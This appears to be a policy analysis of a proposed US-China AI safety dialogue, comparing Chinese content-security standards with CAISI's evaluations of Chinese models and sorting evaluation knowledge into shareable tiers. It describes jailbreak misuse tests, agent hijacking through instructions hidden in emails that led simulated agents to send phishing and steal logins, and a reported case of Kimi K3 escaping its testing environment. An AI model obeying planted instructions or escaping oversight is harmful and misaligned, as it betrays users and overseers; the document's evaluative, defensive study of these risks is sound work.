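MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange of information without bargaining. Each side would explain how it finds, measures and reduces a particular risk, and neither would adopt a precaution only because the other had. They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and cite the 2024 nuclear understanding as a precedent. They argue that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement, but each had its own reasons to follow the policy.

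Other analysts want to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. Sun also thinks mutually acceptable red lines will be essential, at least for nuclear command.

A pure exchange is easier to start because it needs no concession from either president, but it also gives each side less reason to continue. If the Chinese delegation learns nothing from one meeting, for example, it can skip the next without losing anything. MacCarthy and Schonander seem unsure how far they want the dialogue to go. They accept that red lines and limits on releases might come once trust has grown, but conclude that the parties should not even aim for shared norms. Bessent's phrase "exchange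 best practices" fits their proposal. Trump's "joint guardrails" sounds much more like a negotiation, and the administration has not explained how the two are compatible.

### Who should be in the room

Nearly all analysts call for technical experts, but it is harder to decide which institutions they should come from. MacCarthy and Schonander propose experts from key government agencies, accompanied by officials senior enough to match whoever China sends. This suits the United States, where CAISI and the NSA are government agencies, better than it suits China, where much of the testing experience is in institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. A Chinese delegation drawn only from ministries could leave out the people who run the tests.

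Asia Society's analysts think China's working-level expertise is most likely to come from CnAISDA's members and convening scientists, though none of them has formal authority to negotiate. They would also watch whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese team, as a clue to Beijing's approach. On the American side, they consider CAISI indispensable but would probably leave the NSA out of the first meetings because it is an intelligence agency. They say American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

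Singer would also bring in the American developers. They know their models best, and they could warn officials before a briefing gave away trade secrets or national-security information. He acknowledges that companies have their own interests. A developer might, for instance, call a method secret to keep competitors from seeing how thin its testing was. CAISI could check such claims if its staff attended the meetings.

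The seniority of the delegates is a separate problem. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the CAC. He would have authority that no Chinese evaluator has, but he would also make the meeting political. The trade setting also favours political over technical talks. In September both governments put AI on the agenda of their trade teams, which might end the mismatch seen at Geneva because neither side would lead with its technical people.

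### Hacking first, or biological and nuclear weapons?

Analysts usually list cyber risks first. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list begins with offensive hacking, and Cai's begins with cyberattacks. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy discusses AI-enabled cyber incidents before biological risks, because a suspicious government could mistake a cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

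In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this the turning point that revived official talks. Bessent had been worrying publicly about AI-driven attacks on banks, and criminals who carry out such attacks threaten both countries' financial systems.

In their summary, Asia Society's analysts expect the first confidence-building steps to cover cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, but they later suggest that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may offer "the most tractable early agenda for technical exchange". Neither government wants such abilities to spread to third parties, and both have listed these risks in official documents. The analysts argue that cybersecurity is particularly sensitive because of recent revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure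 and complaints that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones.

Events since July support their caution about cyber. On 20 November, a day after the summit, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said attackers were already using, The Straits Times reports. After making this accusation, the administration would struggle to explain to Congress why its evaluators were briefing China on hacking tests.

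The two governments can agree that terrorists should not get a model's help with a weapon and still be willing to tell each other very little about how they test for it. Singer wants the talks to concentrate on extreme risks but would exclude specialist knowledge of dual-use biology. The NNSA's nuclear tests are classified.

On shared interest alone, the case for discussing weapons is stronger than the case for discussing hacking. Both governments have intelligence services that benefit from hacking, while neither gains if a small group learns to make a pathogen. But the first meetings could cover topics that don't require choosing between the two. Singer gives organising a red team as an example of an opening topic, and Xiao suggests terminology. The choice becomes pressing when someone asks for a worked example.

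### What to keep off the agenda

The American proposals agree most on keeping chip export controls separate from safety talks. CNAS accepted that China would bring up the controls but wanted the working group to move on quickly. Singer rejects any deal in which Washington eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander want a separate forum for chips, and would also bar Washington from using safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

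This last point matters because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to treat any pressure on them as an attack on its industry, and Cai warns against using "AI security" as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The US government also encourages open models. The Brookings proposal still calls for both sides to work on the technical problem of keeping an open model safe after other people have modified it.

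They would also leave out Chinese access to the most capable American models. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Triolo calls the idea of such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Leaving it out would remove an American grievance, but Chinese testers would have to judge the riskiest American systems from what American officials chose to tell them. Cai's first principle is reciprocity, and she writes that China would not accept being "folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines.

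Some writers doubt that chips can be kept out of the safety talks. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. In the same article, Triolo argues that a strategy that portrays Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. The Fudan researchers regard chips as the most "readily verifiable test" of whether either side is sincere about AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race and predicted tighter controls whatever happened.

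On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened chip controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still met three days later, so new controls do not automatically end talks between the leaders. It is harder to say whether Chinese engineers would get permission to describe their test methods in the same month as new controls, especially if that permission has to come through the trade officials negotiating over the chips.

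## What do American and Chinese tests measure?

The tests that Chinese rules require are mostly content-security tests, which look for output that breaks political, social or legal rules. CAISI's tests mostly measure what a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. This is catastrophic-risk testing, which looks for abilities or behaviour that could cause mass harm. But Chinese institutes also test for extreme risks, and CAISI has also scored Chinese models on how often they repeat Communist Party positions.

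The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which adds to the confusion. TC260's own English title for its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) uses "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed it to "safety", reasoning that the document mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. An American official who hears that a Chinese model has passed its safety assessment may assume that assessors tested whether it would help make bioweapons, but they will mostly have looked for content such as subversion, discrimination and defamation.

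### The Chinese content-security assessment

TC260 issued its requirements in February 2024 to support China's 2023 rules on generative AI. A national standard based on them, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 with the same pass marks. Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (eight risks, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information)
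- discrimination (nine risks)
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets (five)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or endangering someone's health (seven)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance (two)

The developer writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14, and updates it every month. Human checkers score the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the developer repeats the check with keyword searches and classifiers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

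A separate test covers refusals. The developer writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers to political questions rather than refuse them all.

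The training data must also pass tests. Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96% of 4,000 manually checked items must be clean.

The 90% pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, which makes it poor at catching rare and serious harms. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a developer's question bank are about promoting terrorism, a model that answers those 50 badly and the rest well would score about 97.5% and pass. The scoring procedure also involves very little elicitation. It does not mention tools, repeated attempts or disguised requests, although assessors do score the model's raw output before any filtering. The national standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If they reuse those questions in the assessment, a good score partly reflects memory.

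The developer submits the result to the regulator when it files its service. Under the 2024 requirements, the developer can run the assessment itself or hire an agency. The assessor marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". At least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, must sign a self-assessment. Missing a requirement does not automatically end the application, because the developer can explain what it has tried and how it plans to comply. Companies that build on someone else's model must use one that the regulator already has on file.

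In its introduction to the national standard, CSET doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. Some of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, helped to draft the standard.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI had published five assessments of Chinese models by August 2026. The last two appeared in July, after the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, so either the instruction did not cover them or it took effect later.

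| Models | Published | What CAISI tested | Party narratives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability in five fields, cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards | No |
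| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | Cyber ability | No |

The cyber tests resemble the hacking exercises described at the start but are much harder. One, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Testers award flags for 16 achievements, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes.

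*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws tested, while the best American models did so with an average of 20.

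The same two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. This shows that a model anyone can download can break into a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

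Even these scores depend on who runs the test. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4%, with a standard error of about one point, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) earlier that month. The joint assessment does not explain the difference.

To compare models across many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that model a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would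 solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that outsiders had not seen. Chinese developers have reason to want to know how CAISI made its estimate, and to dispute it.

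### Misuse and hijacking

CAISI's misuse tests measure whether a model will help someone with bad intentions. To assess DeepSeek's models, testers sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

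The GLM-5.2 assessment was more careful. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, because many hacking tasks also have innocent uses. CAISI tried the requests with and without public jailbreaks and measured how much useful detail the answers contained. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though CAISI scored only whether the model complied and in how much detail, so a confident wrong answer would have counted as compliance.

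Hijacking differs in that the user is the victim. NIST defines it as hiding malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent do something its user doesn't want. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

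CAISI has since built its own private test, HijackEval, which plants instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, testers try 31 public attacks on practice cases, then measure how often the most effective one succeeds on new cases. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks needed more tries against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek, which suggests that Chinese models need not always have weak security.

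CAISI sets no pass marks in these assessments. It compares Chinese models with American ones, so a Chinese model can look bad simply because American models do better. It tests American models with the developer's external safeguards switched off when measuring ability, and switched on, as they are for the public, when measuring misuse. It downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so its results may not match what users of the Chinese companies' own services would see.

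### The political content of American tests

CAISI's political testing came from an instruction in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" (quoted in Khanna, 2026).

CAISI's first attempt used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST emphasized that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American ones, but the underlying rates are less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American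 models.

For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI expanded the set of questions and published a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with. The model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers to questions in English, French and Japanese as to questions in Mandarin. A possible reason for the difference is that public chatbots often have extra filters that downloaded models lack.

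CAISI's three assessments from 2026 contain no political score, and in August Khanna asked the Commerce Department whether it would test for party propaganda. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official who worked on AI diplomacy, proposes making ideological alignment with a foreign adversary part of American testing standards. The essay also claims that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin, but CAISI's published results do not support that. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English.

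### Chinese work on extreme risks

Chinese official documents also cover risks beyond content. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 told developers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, or that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But this was a general warning with no question bank or pass mark, and the 2025 national standard dropped the chapter that contained it. TC260 now deals with these risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

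The CAC, which regulates AI services, has gone further in 2026. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the CAC recently required safety tests, controls on behaviour, traceability of models and protection against loss of control. Officials from the CAC and the state planning commission have also visited Chinese developers to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. If these requirements come with real tests, they matter more for an exchange than the content standard does, because they would give Chinese evaluators a legal reason to do the kind of work CAISI does.

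Political leaders have encouraged this. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements. MIRI chose its quotations to make the case for cooperation, and speeches do not show what any laboratory tests.

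The most specific Chinese work comes from research institutes and companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped draft TC260's 2024 requirements, later wrote its risk management framework with Concordia AI. Concordia has since worked with Z.ai on a scheme, described by Lee and Hedlin, for deciding how to release a model. A "green zone" model is safe to publish in full. A "yellow zone" model needs a staged release, access only for approved researchers, or hosting on the company's own servers while evaluators examine it. For a "red zone" model, the developer suspends release until a review is complete.

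This is a threshold system like those American developers use, and it addresses the problem that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. How much it constrains anyone is still unclear. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, so outsiders couldn't work out which zone the model belonged in.

### One question, two verdicts

The two systems can disagree widely about detention camps in Xinjiang. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that when researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open models about the Uyghur camps, it answered that there was no evidence they existed.

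A Chinese content-security assessor would very probably pass this answer. It matches the government's position, and it contains nothing that a regulator would call subversive, separatist or harmful to the national image. In CAISI's narrative test, the same answer would count as agreement with a party talking point and would raise the model's score for censorship. (Neither verdict would decide the whole assessment, since the answer is one among many.)

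The researchers then put the question to a second model, trained on the DeepSeek model's outputs. It answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The verdicts would be the reverse of those on the DeepSeek model's answer, as CAISI would have no objection and the Chinese assessor would probably mark the answer as harming the national image.

Refusing to answer might not satisfy the Chinese assessor either. The national standard requires a model to answer questions on certain subjects, including ethnicity. If the developer put this question in the set the model must answer, a refusal would count toward the 5% limit.

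The two sides disagree mainly about which answers are correct, and exchanging testing methods would not change that. Both write a bank of sensitive questions, grade the answers and report a percentage. Both also describe what they penalise as false information, worded as "false and harmful" in the Chinese standard and "inaccurate and misleading" in NIST's summary.

### What could go on a shared agenda

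The clearest overlap is whether models help with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI tests for this, TC260 has warned about it, and the two sides would agree on which answers are correct. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests exchanging information on the best ways to red-team models for this risk. It also cites a recent evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons.

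Chinese assessors could contribute their approach to measuring refusals. They must check both that a model refuses dangerous questions and that it answers harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything fails. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment reported how often models answered dangerous questions, but not how often they wrongly refused harmless ones. A safeguard that also blocks chemistry students' legitimate questions will not last long in a commercial product. In return, CAISI could explain why it reports weapons and hacking separately instead of averaging them.

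Hijacking is a promising topic because it gets less attention and is less political. Under the Chinese national standard, developers should monitor inputs for injection attacks, but assessors only check that they have the relevant documents and logs. CAISI measures how often the attacks succeed. Banks in both countries that use AI agents to read their email have equal reason to care about these attacks.

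Loss of control would be harder. Xi and the CAC have both raised it, and Khanna's letter describes Kimi K3 escaping a testing environment in August and reaching the open internet. But CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models do not measure it directly, and the Chinese requirements are new. The two sides could start by agreeing on which behaviours count as loss of control, such as leaving the test environment or hiding actions from the tester.

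### Would an exchange help China censor?

A sceptic could object that talks about "AI safety" would drift into helping Chinese developers pass their political tests. Part of this worry is about wording, since American officials who endorse Chinese "safety assessments" in general terms also endorse the rules on subversion. A written agenda that names the harms it covers would solve the wording problem fairly easily.

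The technical part of the worry is more serious, because methods for making a model refuse reliably don't depend on the subject. Engineers who learn to build a better classifier for questions about nerve agents can use the same method on questions about Tiananmen Square, whatever the agenda of the exchange.

Still, Chinese developers probably need little American help with censorship. The standards already call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers for all 31 risks. Some shared topics, such as measuring whether a model can build a browser exploit or how uncertain a score is, would not help a censor at all. If American officials are worried about helping censors, they could start with those topics and with hijacking, and leave techniques for strengthening refusals until later.

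Conversely, Beijing may worry that CAISI would bring up Taiwan or Xinjiang. CAISI's 2026 assessments show that it can test a Chinese model without raising such subjects. But Khanna wants the propaganda results published again, so an American delegation that agreed to leave out political content could face criticism in Congress.

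## Which parts of evaluation knowledge could be shared without revealing capabilities?

American and Chinese evaluators could share most of what they know about running a test, including definitions, reporting formats, statistics and general test software. They could share very little about the most dangerous test tasks or about how unreleased models performed on them. Elicitation methods and ways of testing safeguards fall in between. MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging "testing protocols, red teaming, and other techniques", which covers almost all of these categories, so officials would have to decide item by item what to share.

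### Three questions

An official who has to approve an item for exchange could ask:

1. Does it reveal what the sender's models or agencies can do?
2. Does it make the receiver more capable?
3. Does it help a developer pass the test without being safe?

These questions and the four tiers below are this reference's own grouping, which neither government uses. They build on earlier work about what rivals can safely discuss.

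The first two questions come largely from *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a study of which subjects participants in unofficial US-China dialogues could discuss without leaking sensitive information. Guest and Williams were worried about "proliferation", which means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use ability, and "unintended capabilities disclosure", where a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how strong that country's AI is.

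Bucknall and colleagues, who make the most detailed argument about testing, consider four risks of cooperating on AI safety. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the side that shares, expose other strategic secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. This last risk comes mainly from access and personal contact, which are a counterintelligence matter. Bucknall and colleagues rate shared protocols as a minimal risk on all four counts, because protocols record what both sides already know. They rate evaluation as a moderate risk for exposing secrets and between minimal and moderate for the rest. Their main concern is that the other side could pick up the specialist knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with hacking or weapons.

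These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and each covers a whole field. Evaluation includes both the formula for a confidence interval and a list of questions about nerve agents, so no single rating fits it well. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* also identifies whole subjects. It compares more than 40 American and Chinese documents to find common ground and sets aside topics that are too sensitive. Two evaluators who agree to discuss biological risk still have to decide whether to discuss only definitions or also the test questions.

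The third question is whether a test would still work on either country's models once developers have seen it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that an evaluation should not be in the model's training data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers can't game them. Its more than 100 contributors included researchers from Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic.

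### One cyber score

A recent British test shows how much an outsider can learn from a score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which the UK AI Security Institute built to simulate the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network had single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and attack-detection software on each machine. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

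OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Britain chose to publish this result, and its cyber security agency used it to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Suppose instead that only an American company and CAISI had seen the model, and that CAISI gave its Chinese counterparts only the result: solved in every run, 15.4 hours, $168.

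The score would reveal a great deal about what the sender can do. A Chinese intelligence analyst would learn that the United States could automate an attack on a well-protected network, and which protections had failed to stop it. The price per run shows the possible scale, since $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. The time an attack takes would help a defender decide whether to staff a night shift, since an attack that began at 5 p.m. would be over before 8:30 the next morning.

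A failure would also be informative. According to Guest and Williams, disclosure can hurt a country by letting a rival invest in countering a known strength, target a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain. A Chinese analyst who learned that the best American model had failed on Zero Energy might conclude that a similar network was safe for another year.

Sharing the score would not directly make the receiver more capable, because the score contains no technique. It does prove that the attack is possible at a known price, which could lead a rival developer to put more money into the same ability. Sharing the simulated network would be much worse, because a developer could train a model on it.

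The score alone does not help a developer pass without being safe. But the British institute pointed out that bigger budgets and better supporting software could improve the results. A developer that knew the test's name and the usual cost of success could run its own model on a smaller budget and report that the model had failed.

The first question is therefore the main reason to withhold this score. The answer would be much the same if the model were already on sale, because the British institute tested it with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do.

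Caveats make evaluation results more revealing, because they give a foreign analyst a much more accurate picture of what the model can and can't do. The British institute, for example, explained that nobody was defending the network, that one Windows protection was off, and that a router mistake let the models reach internal services more easily than intended. A careful evaluator still has to include such details, since readers would otherwise overestimate the model.

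Withholding an unreleased model's score protects less than it seems to, because outsiders can estimate the score from public results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports the British institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. An analyst can extend that trend to the next model, so secrecy hides only how far the model's actual score differs from the estimate. That difference can be large, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted.

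### Four tiers

The table applies the three questions to each kind of testing knowledge, assuming the test concerns a dangerous ability. Tests on harmless subjects would usually belong in a more open tier.

| Item | Reveals the sender's capabilities? | Makes the receiver more capable? | Helps a developer pass without being safe? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting formats | No | No | No | Freely shareable |
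| Statistical methods | No | Barely | No | Freely shareable |
| General test software | No | Slightly | No | Freely shareable |
| Thresholds described in words | Slightly | No | Slightly | Freely shareable |
| General elicitation practice | Slightly | Yes, if new | No | Shareable after review |
| Task designs | Depends on the risk | Slightly | Somewhat | Shareable after review |
| Methods for testing safeguards | Can show weak points | Somewhat | Yes, if specific | Shareable after review |
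| Results on released models | Yes, but much is already public | Barely | If detailed | Shareable only in aggregate |
| Results on unreleased models | Yes | Barely | Barely | Not shareable |
| Actual tasks | Often | Yes | Yes | Not shareable |
| Exact pass marks | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Not shareable |

A blank reporting form could be shared freely because it gives nothing away. It could start from the caveats in the Zero Energy test, with fields for whether the safeguards were on, whether anyone was defending the network, how much the evaluator spent and how recent the software patches were. Bucknall and colleagues also think that general programs for running evaluations probably expose nothing sensitive. Their examples are Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which the international network of AI safety institutes has already used in a pilot test.

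Evaluators could share capability thresholds described in words, but not the exact pass conditions for their tests, because a developer could tune a model to fall just short of them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates a capability threshold, which may be fairly abstract, from the pass condition on particular tests. Developers set the pass condition some distance below the threshold so that they get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Officials could agree, for example, that substantial help with cyberattacks crosses a threshold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names carefully defined thresholds as something competitors may want to share.

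Advice on eliciting a model's capabilities could be shared after review. General advice, such as giving a model tools and several attempts, is common knowledge, but a rival could directly use a new technique that makes a model much better at long tasks in its own product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar choice for companies that work with outside testers. A company that cares most about security might share the model's standing instructions and a list of what it can do, while one that cares more about accurate tests might also share the design of the software that lets the model act as an agent.

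A reviewer could start by checking whether a technique is already public. Some methods have clearly spread. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests have methods in common with American and British ones. It also reports that Chinese laboratories had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities, so sharing general advice might help.

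Evaluators can often explain the design of a test without revealing its contents. For example, a human uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people carry out a difficult or dangerous task. Researchers could describe how they recruited participants and what the comparison group received, but keep the steps of the task secret.

Safeguard tests need the most careful review. If CAISI gave Chinese testers a new attack that gets past the safeguards of American models, the testers could use it on those models. A Chinese developer could also block that one attack and pass the test while similar attacks still worked. CAISI could share its scoring method and attacks that are already public, and hold back new attacks until developers had fixed the weaknesses they exploit. Tests of monitoring systems, which watch a model after release, seem easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating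 on them does not carry the same risks as cooperating on tests of the models themselves.

Evaluators can share some findings only in aggregate, by publishing the overall result and withholding the details. NIST did this when it published CAISI's results for DeepSeek's models, including results from private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, follows a stricter rule. It reports an overall grade for each system but pools the results for each type of hazard and attack across systems, so readers can't tell which system is weakest against which attack. Its developers treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. They also decided that results for each system and hazard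 should have margins of error, which this version could not provide.

Pooling works less well between governments. It hides which company's model did badly, but a rival government mostly wants to know how good the country's models are overall. If CAISI averaged the scores of five American companies' models, the Chinese side would still learn roughly how good American models are. Coarser results would reveal less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out options for disclosing the findings of independent assessments, which include saying nothing, confirming that a review took place, and publishing a rating or a fuller report. A rating such as "adequate safeguards" would often be enough for an exchange about methods.

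The tasks used to test dangerous abilities are not shareable, because they do badly on all three questions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends tests with several checkpoints, because partial progress gives the tester more information. A developer can also use those checkpoints to train a better hacking model, by rewarding it for reaching each one.

Results on unreleased models are the most debatable item to share. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the United States and China could deliberately update each other on their internal AI capabilities, so that each government could judge whether the other was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system, and that this would build trust for later verification. Guest and Williams agree that governments have sometimes made relations more stable by deliberately revealing their capabilities. They are less sure about the effect on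 an AI race, since formal models give conflicting results on whether more disclosure makes a race more dangerous.

That is a good argument for letting presidents or their senior advisers share such results deliberately, but a weak one for letting testers do so in a meeting about methods, because that strategic decision isn't theirs to make.

### Cyber, biological, nuclear and loss-of-control tests

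The same item can be much more sensitive in one risk area than in another. Cyber test scores are sensitive because the US and Chinese governments hack each other, and each would like to know what the other can automate. A cyber result can also expose the sender's own defences. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the model found weaknesses in highly secure American systems within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made the stronger claim that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". A Chinese intelligence service would be very interested to know which account was right.

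In biology, test questions are more dangerous to share than scores. A score shows how much a model might help someone make a pathogen, which is useful to know but gives a government little advantage over its rival. A detailed question about making a pathogen could help anyone who got hold of it, including a terrorist who stole it from either government.

Biological tests are also fairly easy to split into safe and unsafe parts. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much dangerous biomedical detail models give away, shows how. Its release plan makes these parts public:

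- the list of risks and their definitions
- cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios
- redacted templates for the prompts
- a four-level scale for how much an answer discloses
- the code for scoring and statistics
- overall results

It replaces dangerous details with placeholders and restricts access to material that can't be cleaned up. CAISI and a Chinese institute could discuss everything on this list. The four-level scale would be a good place to start, because evaluators who rate the same answer differently can't compare their models.

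When AI models are tested on nuclear weapons, even the grading is sensitive because it draws on the graders' knowledge of weapon design. Someone who saw a hundred graded answers could work out from the marks which ideas were correct, even without the grader's explanations, so the usual approach of sharing the scoring method and hiding the questions doesn't work well. Weapons may still be the easiest early subject, as Asia Society's analysts suggest, but the two sides would have to leave out the nuclear tests and could discuss NNSA's classifiers instead.

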